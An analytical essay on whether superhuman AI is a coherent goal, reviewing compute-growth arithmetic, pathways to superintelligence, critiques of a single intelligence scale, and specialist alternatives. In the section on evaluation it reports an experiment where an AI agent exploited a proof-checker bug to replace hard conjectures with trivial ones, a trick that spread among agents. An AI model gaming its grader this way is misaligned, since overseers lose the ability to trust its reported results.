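1.5 (more computing per dollar) × 2.5 (more spending) × 3 (more efficient algorithms) = 11.25.

They round this down to 10, which is the yearly growth factor for "effective compute". This measure counts an algorithm that needs a third of the computation as having three times the hardware. Ten years at this rate would multiply effective compute by 10 billion. That would be enough to run 10 billion copies of a model for every copy that can run today, which is more copies than there are people on Earth.

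Small changes to the factors make a very large difference over a decade. With a more recent estimate of 6 for algorithms, the yearly product is 22.5 and the ten-year total is about 33 trillion. If spending stopped growing, the product would be 4.5 and the total about 3.4 million. Genewein and colleagues stress that each factor is uncertain and that past trends may not continue.

Even a much slower trend would make today's abilities cheap. If the cost of a fixed AI workload fell fourfold each year, a job that costs $1 billion now would cost about $244,000 in six years and less than $1,000 in ten. The forced Navier–Stokes proof is one of their examples of work that almost anyone could then afford to repeat. This could transform the economy even if no model became more capable than today's best.

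The arithmetic does not show how computing power turns into ability. The same tenfold yearly growth in effective compute would add a fixed amount of ability each year if ability rises with the logarithm of compute, but would multiply ability by ten each year if it rises in proportion. Researchers also measure the algorithmic factor by how much less computation it now takes to reach a fixed level of performance, such as that of a well-known 2012 image classifier, which does not show how much computation an unprecedented result would need.

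Scaling laws, which are curves fitted to the results of smaller models, fill part of this gap. They have often predicted the performance of larger models well. But Genewein and colleagues point out that they sometimes fail, and a curve fitted to today's benchmarks can't establish what happens far beyond them.

### Four pathways to superintelligence

Genewein and colleagues describe four pathways from AGI to ASI, which could all happen at once.

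Scaling, which means training larger models on more data with more computing power, has driven most of the recent progress and is the only pathway with enough history to extrapolate from. But more computation alone is rarely enough. Chess engines, for example, beat people because they evaluate positions well and ignore most of the possible moves.

**New paradigms** would replace or substantially change today's methods. Genewein and colleagues report a fairly broad consensus that the current recipe won't reach even AGI without additions, such as the ability to keep learning after training. They regard these additions as an evolution of the current paradigm. A true shift, which might involve a completely new architecture or brain-like hardware, is nearly impossible to forecast. The position therefore depends partly on inventions that nobody can describe yet, though it doesn't assume that making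 today's language models bigger will be enough.

**Collectives** are groups of AI agents that divide work as companies and research institutes do. They could have less bureaucracy, since an AI chief executive might talk to every employee. It is unclear how much a group of near-identical copies would gain from working together, because human organisations benefit from members with different skills.

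**Recursive improvement** means that AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI that speeds up research further. AI systems could improve the code and chip designs behind their successors. They could also produce proofs, tools and training data that later models build on, or become more efficient by specialising. Genewein and colleagues compare specialisation to the division of labour in human societies, noting that Einstein could not have derived general relativity if he had needed to farm or hunt to survive.

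In theory, recursive improvement could be faster than exponential. If the first doubling of ability took a year and each later doubling took half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings would fit into two years. This is the mathematical "singularity" that gave the popular idea its name. Real processes reach limits long before that, and there is no historical precedent for estimating when this one would reach them.

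### What could slow progress

Genewein and colleagues list seven frictions, with possible ways around each of them. They regard the importance of all seven as an open question.

| Friction | How it could slow progress | What might offset it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Developers run out of good new training data | Simulations, data that models generate, methods that need less data |
| Economics and resources | Spending, chips and energy can't grow fast enough | Revenue from AI, greater efficiency, more infrastructure |
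| Limits of neural networks | Large pretrained networks don't lead to AGI, even with additions | Further research and new paradigms |
| Harder research | Each advance takes more effort than the last | Large numbers of AI researchers |
| Abstraction barrier | Models that learn from human concepts can't form new ones | Collectives, learning through interaction with the world |
| Evaluation | Nobody can measure general ability well above the human level | AI that helps to write and grade tests |
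| Deliberate slowdown | Accidents, public opposition or regulation hold development back | Economic and military competition |

Several of the offsets assume AI that is already good at research, so they won't help if progress stalls before then. This assumption looks fairly safe for mathematics and software after the mathematical results of 2026. It is less safe for fields where researchers have to wait for physical experiments, including the manufacture of better chips.

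The abstraction barrier is the most direct challenge to the idea of a superhuman model. Alexander Lerchner, one of the paper's authors, proposes that computation alone can't discover basic new concepts, because that takes an experiencing agent to connect symbols with physical reality. Genewein and colleagues illustrate this by imagining a modern model trained on as much text as today, but with only the scientific knowledge available before Newton. They think it highly improbable that the model would arrive at general relativity without calculus or universal gravitation to build on. If the barrier is real, current models may owe their superhuman results entirely to speed and memory.

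The thought experiment is less decisive than it looks, because getting from pre-Newtonian science to relativity took many people several centuries, with new observations along the way. A fairer test would let the system run experiments with instruments, which is roughly the remedy Genewein and colleagues suggest. Progress would then be limited by the speed of those experiments. The AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Landymore mentions, doesn't settle the matter, because Genewein and colleagues class automated theorem proving as mostly exploration within concepts that people supplied, and mathematics doesn't require extracting concepts from raw sensory data.

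The evaluation problem matters because training improves whatever the grader rewards. In one experiment that Genewein and colleagues describe, a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures at a simulated mathematics conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly through the group. Some agents reported the cheating and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no way to stop it. A self-improving system with a flawed grader could keep raising its scores without becoming more capable.

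### Does a higher average mean superiority in every domain?

The continuum argument concerns average performance, whereas Genewein and colleagues define ASI by superiority on virtually all tasks. The two are connected, but only loosely. Suppose that every task has a score *xᵢ* from 0 to 1, where 1 is the best achievable, and that the weights *wᵢ* add up to 1. If the weighted average is *A*, then for any single task *j*

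*xⱼ* ≥ 1 − (1 − *A*)/*wⱼ*,

because the weighted shortfall on one task can't be larger than the total shortfall. With ten equally weighted domains and an average of 0.95, no domain can score below 0.5. With 1,000 equally weighted tasks and the same average, a model could score zero on 50 of them.

A high enough average therefore requires a high score on any task with a large weight, which supports the position. But Legg and Hutter give extremely small weights to environments as complicated as a hospital ward, so a system could come very close to the maximum on their measure and still be bad at nursing. Genewein and colleagues accept that real systems may be jagged, and that agents with similar scores below the maximum may have very different capabilities.

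This doesn't make the goal incoherent, since matching or beating the best people at each task requires no overall scale. But the continuum doesn't imply that a system that keeps getting more intelligent on average will eventually meet that requirement. That depends on whether improvements in one domain carry over to the others, which is an empirical question.

### A superhuman model or a superhuman organisation?

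Genewein and colleagues say that the collective pathway could create "superhuman organizations" even if no individual instance far surpasses people. Such an organization may not be a superhuman model. If every instance is a copy of the same weights, it is reasonable to call the collective one model, though its superiority comes largely from the number of copies and the software that coordinates them. But a market of differently trained specialists is not one model in any ordinary sense.

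Extra copies also help much more with some tasks than with others. A thousand copies can check a thousand cases of a proof at once, but they add little to a long calculation in which each step depends on the previous one. In a live negotiation, one instance has to reply within seconds. Other copies could draft alternatives, but that only helps if the system can tell which is best. A company of human-level AI agents might therefore have a milder version of the weakness at real-time conversation that Bostrom saw in human companies.

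If individual instances stayed at about human level, the collective pathway could still transform science and the economy. But to build a model that is itself superhuman in every domain, developers would have to make each instance more capable, through scaling, new paradigms or recursive improvement.

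## The view that intelligence has no single scale to surpass

Genewein and colleagues treat intelligence as a continuum, with humans somewhere along it. Critics deny that this continuum exists, and some conclude that "smarter than humans" is meaningless. Critics make three charges against the idea of a general superhuman model: that it is contradictory or meaningless, too vague to use, or a poor guide for research. People often confuse these charges, but an idea can be vague without being contradictory, and a precise goal can still be a bad one.

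### Kelly's argument against a ladder of intelligence

The technology writer Kevin Kelly presented a popular version of the case in *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017). He argued that intelligence has many dimensions and that it is therefore meaningless to call anything "smarter than humans". In his view, people wrongly picture intelligence as a single scale, like loudness, with small animals at the low end, geniuses near the high end and AI eventually above everyone. If that picture were right, zoologists should be able to rank a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence, but they can only measure different kinds of thinking separately. A squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is much worse than people at most other things.

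Kelly also denies that humans have general-purpose minds. He argues that human intelligence is a very specific kind that evolved to keep one species alive. The AI researcher Yann LeCun likewise calls human intelligence specialised. Kelly also cites the engineering maxim that nothing can be the best at everything, because every design involves trade-offs. He therefore expects AI to be "extra-human", meaning outside human experience but not necessarily above it.

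Much of this is plausible, but it doesn't make the concept meaningless. Kelly predicts that no single entity will be better than people at everything they do, and that prediction can only be true or false if "better at everything" means something. The maxim about trade-offs is also a claim about what engineers can build, so evidence could refute it.

In his more recent *Three Modes of Cognition* (2026), Kelly compares AI with people on three dimensions. He says that the book knowledge of language models "greatly exceeds the capabilities of humans", but he thinks they still lack a reliable sense of the physical world and the ability to keep learning on the job. The comparison leaves open whether AI could eventually lead on all three.

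### Being better on every dimension

*Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply to Kelly from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, points out that playing centre field in baseball takes several skills, including running, throwing and hitting. Every major league centre fielder is better than the post's author at all of these skills, and is therefore far better at the position, regardless of how much throwing matters compared with hitting.

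The same reasoning works for any number of tasks. Suppose two systems have scores *aᵢ* and *bᵢ* on task *i*. If *aᵢ* ≥ *bᵢ* on every task and *aᵢ* > *bᵢ* on at least one, then

Σ *wᵢaᵢ* > Σ *wᵢbᵢ*

for any positive weights *wᵢ*, because no term of the difference is negative and at least one is positive. Economists call this dominance. Two people who completely disagree about the importance of mathematics and plumbing will still agree on which system is better overall.

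A commenter on the CITP post objected that we know which skills make a good centre fielder, but not which ones make up intelligence. A list of tasks partly avoids this problem, because anyone can check who does better on each task without a theory of the abilities behind it. However, the result covers only the tasks on the list.

Dominance is also hard to achieve. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of at least matching the best humans in any given domain, and the domains are independent. Its chance of doing so in all of 20 domains is about 36%, and in all of 100 domains about 0.6%. The odds are much better if abilities tend to rise together, and whether they do is a statistical question about real models.

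Ordinary usage is less strict. Almost everyone would call humans more intelligent than squirrels, even though humans don't dominate squirrels, which are better at remembering acorns. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a similar point in *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. They agree that intelligence isn't a scalar (a single number), but reply that animal intelligence isn't one either and humans can still "blow chimpanzees out of the water".

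Yudkowsky and Soares are mainly concerned with whether AI could overpower humanity, and a large lead in a few abilities, such as strategy and technological research, might be enough for that. The comparison with chimpanzees shows that a huge gap can exist between two minds with uneven abilities, but not that one will develop between people and AI. It also doesn't show that an AI could be superhuman at everything. An AI that could defeat every army but couldn't translate a poem as well as the best translators would justify their fears without meeting that standard.

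### Could minds be too different to compare?

Some critics go further and deny that different minds can be compared at all. Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, call this view pluralism. Pluralists think there are many capacities, each of which makes sense only in the setting where it developed, while realists think intelligence is one universal capacity that systems have to different degrees.

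Pluralists give the example of the desert ant, which finds its way home across featureless ground by keeping track of how far and in which direction it has walked. This would work badly in a forest full of obstacles, where an animal that used landmarks would do better. A realist can say that ants and humans solve the same problem, path planning, by different methods. A pluralist replies that "path planning" is a description human observers impose on the ant, and that the ant is not working on that problem. Pluralists likewise doubt that a language model that outputs the right sum is "doing arithmetic" as a person does.

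A model can be superhuman at a particular task even if pluralists are right that ranking minds by intelligence is a category mistake. Their view is probably the best argument that "smarter than humans" is meaningless, but "superhuman at arithmetic" only requires agreement on what counts as a right answer. Someone who needs a sum or a translation can compare the model's with a person's, even if they were produced in completely different ways. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) notes that, under approaches like Legg and Hutter's, an AI can be radically non-human and still be compared with people on dimensions such as planning and scientific ability.

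Oldenburg and colleagues also accept an awkward consequence of pluralism. If every way of thinking that works in its own setting counts as intelligent, then nearly every surviving species is intelligent and the word no longer distinguishes anything. They suggest that other properties would be more useful, such as how dangerous a system is to other agents, or how innovative it is compared with them. Judging these properties means comparing different minds, so pluralists seem to need some comparisons too.

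The objection that "more intelligent than humans" is meaningless therefore has some merit when the tasks aren't specified. But a general superhuman model only has to be better than specified people at specified tasks, and the objection doesn't apply to that.

### Savant systems and strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel, philosophers at the University of California, Riverside, give the fullest recent version of the critique in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026). They criticize what they call the linear model, in which AI starts out narrow, reaches human-level general intelligence and then becomes superintelligent.

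They build on the work of another philosopher, Susan Schneider, whose *From LLMs to the Global Brain* (2024) describes current language models as "savant systems", which combine abilities far beyond any person's with deficits that most adults don't have. People can hold only about three to seven items in working memory, and nobody can write a ten-page paper in seconds. But language models make up facts and tend to agree with whatever the user believes.

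Schneider uses "strict AGI" for AI that performs like a normal human on cognitive tasks. She doubts that AI will ever pass through this stage, because developers would have to remove some of a model's superhuman abilities to reach it. She uses "hyperintelligence" for both savant systems and superintelligence.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel prefer the terms "familiar" and "strange" intelligence to "savant", partly because people have long used that word to stereotype autistic people. They use "strange" to mean unlike us, without implying a lower rank. An intelligence is outwardly familiar if it behaves like ours, and inwardly familiar if it works by the same mechanisms. A dog's intelligence is more familiar to us than an octopus's, but even an octopus has to find food and a mate. AI has a different architecture, no evolutionary history and goals that its makers imposed, so they call it the strangest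 intelligence people have yet encountered.

This is a good argument against using the linear model to forecast AI progress. Schneider points out that AI may never go through a recognisably humanlike stage, so anyone waiting for one as a warning could be caught off guard. But she also says that a savant system could become superintelligent without ever being strict AGI, so rejecting the linear model doesn't rule out superintelligence. She leaves open whether AI will reach it, and suggests that AI might remain worse than people at reasoning about consciousness, emotions or morality.

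Chilson and Schwitzgebel consider savant-like AI much more likely than a superintelligence that outperforms people at virtually everything. They expect people to keep some advantages for as long as human and AI architectures differ. Different architectures are a reason to expect different strengths and weaknesses, but they don't show that any particular human advantage will last. Their view, like Kelly's prediction, also presupposes that general superintelligence is a meaningful possibility.

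The critique is a stronger objection to the idea that intelligence will grow exponentially. Exponential growth requires a quantity that grows, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel deny that general intelligence is a quantity. Supporters of recursive improvement can partly avoid this objection by limiting their claim to how good AI is at AI research. But then they need a separate argument that getting better at AI research will make AI better at nursing or negotiation.

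### What tests of a strange intelligence can show

If AI is a strange intelligence, familiar tests become harder to interpret. Chilson and Schwitzgebel discuss adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a classifier mislabel them. Critics have argued that a system that can mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle doesn't really understand what it sees. But a 2019 study by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that the classifiers were responding consistently to real features of the images that people can't see. Optical illusions fool nearly everyone, and nobody takes this as proof that humans lack general intelligence.

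Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that a bizarre failure on one task does not show that a system lacks general intelligence, and that success on one kind of task does not show that it has broad abilities. Language models can score above the human average on IQ tests, for example. In people, solving such puzzles may go along with other abilities, but this is not guaranteed in a machine.

Single failures matter much more for the claim that a model is superhuman at everything. If the model must at least match the best humans on every listed task, one reliable failure refutes the claim. Confirming the claim is much harder. A medical exam can cover just a small part of medicine because people who pass can usually handle most of the rest. An examiner can't assume this about a strange intelligence, so they would have to test far more of the list.

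### How vague is the human standard?

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human-level intelligence a "shifting, vague, and arguably unprincipled" standard. It shifts because people stop treating an achievement as a sign of intelligence once a machine manages it, as happened with chess. It is vague because equally plausible ways of weighing strengths and weaknesses can give very different results. It is arguably unprincipled because it favours whatever humans happen to be good at, such as spelling, even though apes are bad at spelling and presumably have general intelligence too.

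Fixing the tasks, people and date in advance stops the standard from shifting. The bias towards humans is a problem for a theory of intelligence, but much less of one for the word "superhuman", which is a comparison with humans. For example, a hospital deciding whether a model can replace its radiologists doesn't need to know how the model compares with apes.

Vagueness is harder to remove, but a vague concept can still have clear cases. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, which argues that language models already have general intelligence. According to *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, on the philosophy site Daily Nous, they concede that any exact threshold is arbitrary but say that "we recognize paradigm cases without needing exact boundaries". Humans clearly have general intelligence and pocket calculators clearly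 don't. The paper sets aside the view that even humans lack general intelligence, though it calls that view "coherent and philosophically interesting".

This doesn't settle the disputed cases. Daniel Story, commenting on Daily Nous, noted that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by the cognitive tasks that humans can do but dismiss tasks that involve the body as an "anthropocentric bias". Whether current models qualify may depend on whether those tasks count.

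Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, propose dropping "intelligence" from the evaluation of AI and keeping "generality". They found that models with higher scores on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles meant to measure intelligence, were not always the ones whose answers people preferred. Their alternative is the average performance of a model *M* over a distribution *Q* of tasks:

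*E*(*M*) = 𝔼ₜ∼Q [*f*ₘ(*t*)],

where *f*ₘ(*t*) is the model's score on task *t*, from 0 to 1, and *Q* gives the probability of each task. They also want evaluators to report how a model's success varies with difficulty, as Hernández-Orallo and colleagues do.

This avoids any claim about a hidden quantity of intelligence, but someone still has to choose *Q*. An insurance company could use its actual workload, which would give "better than our staff" a definite meaning. For "all cognitive tasks" there is no obvious choice, so the problem of rival weightings returns.

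The charge of vagueness is therefore correct about human-level or superhuman intelligence "in general", especially when a system is ahead on some tasks and behind on others. It is much weaker when someone has specified the tasks, or when one system is ahead on nearly all of them and every reasonable weighting ranks it higher. Genewein and colleagues say their own use of Legg and Hutter's score is "not literal". They use it to think about what happens as a system handles larger and larger classes of tasks, which doesn't require an exact ranking.

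### AGI as a goal for research

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, make the third charge, that the goal is a poor guide. They argue that talk of AGI worsens six "traps" that make it harder to choose good research goals. They write about AGI, but most of what they say applies at least as well to superhuman AI. A better definition would help with only some of the traps, although a common reply is that researchers need nothing more.

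| Trap | What goes wrong | Would a precise definition help? |
|---|---|---|
| Illusion of consensus | People use one term for different goals | Yes, if they state which definition they use |
| Supercharging bad science | Vague concepts produce claims that nobody can test | Mostly |
| Presuming value-neutrality | Researchers present a choice of values as purely technical | Partly, since a task list reveals the choice but doesn't justify it |
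| Goal lottery | Incentives or luck determine which goals researchers adopt | No |
| Generality debt | Developers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for | Partly |
| Normalized exclusion | The people and disciplines affected have no say in the goal | No |

According to reports cited by Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had developed AI systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profits. This definition is far more precise than most, but profit is a poor measure of whether a system is general, or good for the people who use it.

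Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend more specific goals, a greater variety of goals and approaches, and a larger role for other disciplines and affected communities. They would spread computing resources more evenly instead of investing most of them in AGI. They admit they can't rule out a version of AGI research that avoids the traps. But they think the term "AGI" is now so hyped that even a careful definition would not be enough, and that a single unifying goal conflicts with having many goals.

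Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite, as one historical example, the decades in which the field neglected neural networks while industry invested heavily in expert systems, programs built from hand-written rules. This is a good argument against putting nearly everything into one approach, but it does not justify abandoning general AI, which was itself an unfashionable minority interest in the early 2000s and would have benefited from the same pluralism. If the field does want an overarching goal, they suggest "supporting and benefiting human beings", which is a better aim than a high score but at least as vague as AGI.

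Their argument supports making general superhuman AI one goal among several. It doesn't show that the goal is worthless, and it doesn't depend on whether the goal is coherent.

### What would superintelligence be good for?

*What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, a draft book chapter on Stellenbosch University's website, starts from the same view of intelligence as Kelly but focuses on the more practical question of what a superintelligence would be good for. Caterpillars, bats and chimpanzees have abilities that suit their different lives, and more intelligence is not always better. Extra abilities can require more energy or provide information that takes too long to sort through. It therefore matters which abilities a superintelligence would have and what people would want it to do.

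The chapter accepts that a system with superlative abilities on every dimension is "logically possible". It objects that nobody knows how to build one, and that such a system might need so much computation that its answers would come too late to help with a problem such as climate change. A more limited system would be more feasible but might lack the necessary abilities. The chapter concludes that the hoped-for benefits don't justify making climate change worse to develop superintelligence sooner.

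The objection about computation applies to a system close to the limits of what is possible, not to one that outperforms people, as chess engines do. The chapter's doubts about scientific creativity are based on older language models, and the mathematical results of 2026 have considerably weakened those doubts.

Its argument about coordination is stronger. Problems like climate change and poverty persist partly because solving them would require many people to act against their short-term interests. A solution has to be acceptable to those people as well as effective, and it is not clear that one exists or that a more intelligent system could find it. Kelly makes a related objection to what he calls "thinkism", the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. For example, physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still need a particle collider to learn anything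 new about subatomic particles.

These are good reasons to start from a problem and work out which abilities would help with it. Some problems may require broad superhuman ability, since designing a drug, testing it and persuading people to take it require very different skills. For others, a system that is superhuman at one thing may be enough.

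## The view that superhuman specialists are the better goal

If a single superhuman skill is enough for many problems, developers could pursue superhuman performance without generality. Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues (2026) recommend this in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They want the field to drop AGI as its guiding goal and aim for systems that can quickly learn any task that matters and then do it better than people.

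### Are humans general?

When people call human intelligence general, they may mean that an ordinary educated adult can do many different things, such as planning, walking and abstract reasoning. Or they may mean that people can specialise in almost anything, from medicine to plumbing. Goldfeder and colleagues consider both claims circular, because people who make them define generality by what humans can do and then treat humans as the model of it.

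Goldfeder and colleagues use Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the greatest chess player of all time, as their main example. The best computers play far better than he does, and writing a program that beats him is no longer particularly difficult. They conclude that humans are bad at chess and that Carlsen is just much better than most humans. Humans evolved to walk, which feels easy to us but is hard for machines, but not to play chess. Researchers call this mismatch between what is hard for people and what is hard for machines Moravec's paradox.

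In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) had already made a similar argument by comparing intelligence with physical fitness. People who do well at one sport tend to do well at others, so it makes sense to call someone fit, but no amount of fitness would let a person live on Venus. Human thinking has similar limits. People are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but they do worse than a very simple program at finding the longest one. They can solve packing puzzles in two dimensions and, with more trouble, in three, but not in four.

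These examples show that performance far above the human level is possible, but they are weaker evidence that one system can reach it across many tasks. Stockfish beats Carlsen at chess, but unlike him, it can't explain its moves or book a flight.

### The exchange between LeCun and Hassabis

LeCun made the same case on a podcast in December 2025, saying that "there is no such thing as general intelligence" and that people only seem general to themselves. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence".

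Hassabis meant something weaker than Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence, which covers all computable environments. He accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree, but argued that a general architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. In this respect it would resemble a Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. He thinks brains and today's large AI models both come close to this. He also found it amazing that people who evolved to hunt and gather could invent chess at all. Elon Musk agreed with him.

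Goldfeder and colleagues answer that humans are general in neither sense. They doubt that brains are roughly equivalent to Turing machines, and argue that even if they are, real people have limited memory, time and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. The fraction is certainly tiny, since there are 2¹⁰²⁴ (about 10³⁰⁸) different rules for giving a yes-or-no answer based on just ten yes-or-no facts, and nobody could learn more than a minute share of them.

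But almost all of those rules are arbitrary tables that nobody would want to learn. Any finite machine would fail the same test, including the kind Goldfeder and colleagues propose. Hassabis's criterion is too easy to meet, because even a cheap laptop could run any learning program if it had unlimited time and memory. A general-purpose model needs to handle, in a reasonable time, a wide range of tasks that people care about, and neither argument shows whether that is possible.

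Hassabis and LeCun disagreed less about how far AI had come. Fortune (2026) reported that at Davos in January 2026, both said the language models of the time were not a path to human-level intelligence, and Hassabis called them "nowhere near" AGI. Their views later diverged. The Decoder reports that Hassabis now sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity, while LeCun suggests that language models aren't intelligent, because intelligence means solving new problems without prior training.

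### Three tests for a definition

Goldfeder and colleagues think a useful definition of the field's goal must be feasible, meaning something could meet it at least in theory; consistent, meaning a definition of "general" intelligence describes something truly general; and assessable, meaning there is a clear way to measure progress. They find that the leading definitions fail this test.

| Definition | Verdict | Reason |
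|---|---|---|
| *A Definition of AGI*: the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult | Inconsistent | Human thinking isn't general |
| Chollet: efficiency in acquiring skills | Inconsistent | Chollet himself calls human cognition general only "in a limited sense" |
| Legg and Hutter: ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments | Not feasible | No finite system can do well in every computable environment |
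| Morris and colleagues: levels of performance across a wide range of non-physical tasks | Not feasible | Performing so many tasks directly would take unlimited resources |
| OpenAI's charter: outperforming humans at most economically valuable work | Inconsistent and not assessable | It covers only some tasks, and the list of them keeps growing |

(The last row has two verdicts because Goldfeder and colleagues list OpenAI's sentence twice, once wrongly crediting it to Morris and colleagues, and fail it for a different reason each time.)

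The feasibility verdicts are the least convincing. Legg and Hutter's measure is a scale, which can rank systems even if none can reach the top. Morris and colleagues' levels are demanding, but they require much less than "literally anything computable", the target that Goldfeder and colleagues show to be impossible.

The consistency test is mostly about the word "general". If it means "able to do a wide range of things", humans can be both general and limited without contradiction. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that wording matters when it defines the goal of a whole field, because researchers who think of humans as general may settle for imitating them. This is a fair criticism of human-level AI as a goal, but it applies much less to a goal that already involves surpassing people.

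Their point about assessment is stronger. Nobody can test a system on every valuable task, and new tasks keep appearing. They think a definition based on learning avoids this problem because it comes with an obvious measure, how fast a system adapts.

### Chollet's definition of intelligence

The idea of measuring learning instead of performance comes largely from Chollet. He distinguishes skill from intelligence, which is the ability to acquire skills, and argues that developers can give a system skill by building in knowledge or adding training data. In the extreme case, a program could store a huge table of game situations with a good move for each, and look up the closest match. With enough entries it could master any video game, but it would be useless for anything else.

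A real example is OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2. It trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. But within days of its release to the public, players who weren't champions found reliable ways to beat it. It could play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters instead of more than 100.

Chollet therefore defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a stated range of tasks. The definition takes into account a system's priors (the knowledge it starts with), its experience, and how far it has to generalise beyond what it has seen. It amounts to roughly

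intelligence ≈ average over tasks of (skill × generalisation difficulty) / (priors + experience).

In the formal version, the system produces a separate "skill program" for each task and revises it during training. The finished program has to handle new situations by itself. Suppose two systems start with the same knowledge and become equally skilled at an unfamiliar board game, one after 100 games and the other after 100,000. The first is far more intelligent by this definition.

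Chollet calls universal intelligence a "conceptually unsound" goal, because any measure of intelligence needs a defined range of tasks. He would use human tasks, since those are the only ones researchers can currently approach meaningfully. But he sees no reason why human efficiency should be an upper limit, and he expects systems could learn better than people or over a wider range. His argument is therefore compatible with general superhuman AI, as long as someone specifies the range of tasks.

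*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) welcomes Chollet's definition but doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion of intelligence" reduces to efficient learning. Aguilera Briones worries that Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles may measure only aptitude for one kind of puzzle. Chollet does not present his definition as the only valid one, and he accepts that performance is the right measure when the task itself is the goal.

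### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues call their goal Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI). They define it as intelligence "capable of adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do" and of adapting to useful tasks that humans can't do. Unlike Chollet, they don't want to call this intelligence general or to benchmark progress against people.

Proponents expect specialists to outperform generalists because resources are limited. A system that devotes all its resources to predicting protein structures should do that better than one that also has to learn to fold laundry. They see the same pattern in evolution, where a generalist species rarely has the ideal traits for any one environment, and in markets, where firms that don't perform well enough disappear. In machine learning, they cite the no-free-lunch theorem, which says that no method is best for every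 possible problem, and negative transfer, where learning one task makes a model worse at another.

They also accept Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson", that methods which use more computing power tend to beat those built on expert knowledge. They think developers will need to know less and less about proteins to build a protein-folding system, but that the system will still benefit from working only on proteins.

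However, they allow that a single model could match the specialists if it had separate internal parts for different tasks and sent each query to the right one. This concession would make the claim that specialisation wins hard to refute, because if a general model ever beat the best specialists, they could say it had specialised internally. The claim would also no longer be a reason to avoid building general-purpose models.

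Their preferred methods don't clearly favour specialists either. They recommend "world models", which predict how a situation will develop so that the system can plan. They also recommend self-supervised learning, because a system that has to specialise in many things first needs generic knowledge. But developers also use self-supervised learning to pretrain today's general-purpose models.

They argue that language models are a poor basis for long tasks because errors build up. If each step has an independent chance *e* of going wrong and no error can be repaired, the chance of getting *n* steps right is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With a 1% error rate, this chance is less than 1% after 500 steps. The calculation is correct, but it doesn't describe agents that can test their code or check their proofs well, because they can often repair their mistakes.

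### Learning a task or already performing it

A system that could learn to exceed humans at any human task sounds both general and superhuman. To see how much of the disagreement is real, let *τᵢ* be the time a system needs, starting from its current state, to surpass the best people at task *i*. A general-purpose superhuman model has *τᵢ* = 0 for every task on the list where people can be surpassed. SAI only requires *τᵢ* to be finite, though smaller is better. The general-purpose superhuman model would therefore have the best possible adaptation speed on human tasks.

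Chollet's definition avoids this result by treating what a system already knows as priors, so a system gets little credit for a task it has already mastered. Goldfeder and colleagues measure only how fast a system adapts, and a system can adapt quickly just because it already knows nearly everything relevant.

SAI could also produce general superhuman performance. Suppose a system took one week to master any of 1,000 occupations. Its owner could start 1,000 copies, assign one occupation to each, and have 1,000 superhuman specialists a week later. Even if learning law made a copy forget chess, the owner could keep the versions from before and after and add a dispatcher to choose between them for each task. The result could be considered one general model or a bundle of specialists, depending on what counts as one model.

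Much of the disagreement is about when the system learns and where it stores what it learns. Learning speed matters, since a model that needs a week to learn emergency medicine can't help someone having a heart attack. But if learning took only seconds, users would hardly notice the difference between a system that can learn everything and one that can already do everything.

SAI also has trouble with the three tests. Taken literally, it isn't feasible, because no system can exceed humans at tasks such as noughts and crosses, which people can already play perfectly. It is also hard to assess. An evaluator couldn't test "any task" and would have to choose a sample, but Goldfeder and colleagues leave open how to decide which non-human tasks have utility. They also don't specify whether speed is measured in hours, examples or computing power. If it is measured in hours, a system could count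 as more adaptable just by running on more chips. Evaluators would also need human baselines to tell whether a system exceeds humans, though Goldfeder and colleagues consider such baselines largely irrelevant.

Listing the tasks and conditions can probably fix these problems, as it can for a general superhuman model. SAI would then be a useful goal for research on learning, but it would not be much narrower than the goal it is meant to replace.

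### Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services

Several years earlier, Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) had separated learning from competence for a different reason. People call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for being competent. In humans the two usually go together, but an AI developer can train a system, freeze it and release a version that no longer learns. Drexler thought this separation could make very capable AI easier to control.

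In his model, Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), AI systems provide bounded services such as translation, theorem proving or aircraft design. Some services coordinate others, and some develop new ones. When a client needs something that no existing service can do, the development services build and test a system that can. Because AI research consists of tasks that AI can gradually take over, the collection of services can keep improving without any system rewriting itself. Over time, the services would perform almost every task at a superhuman level.

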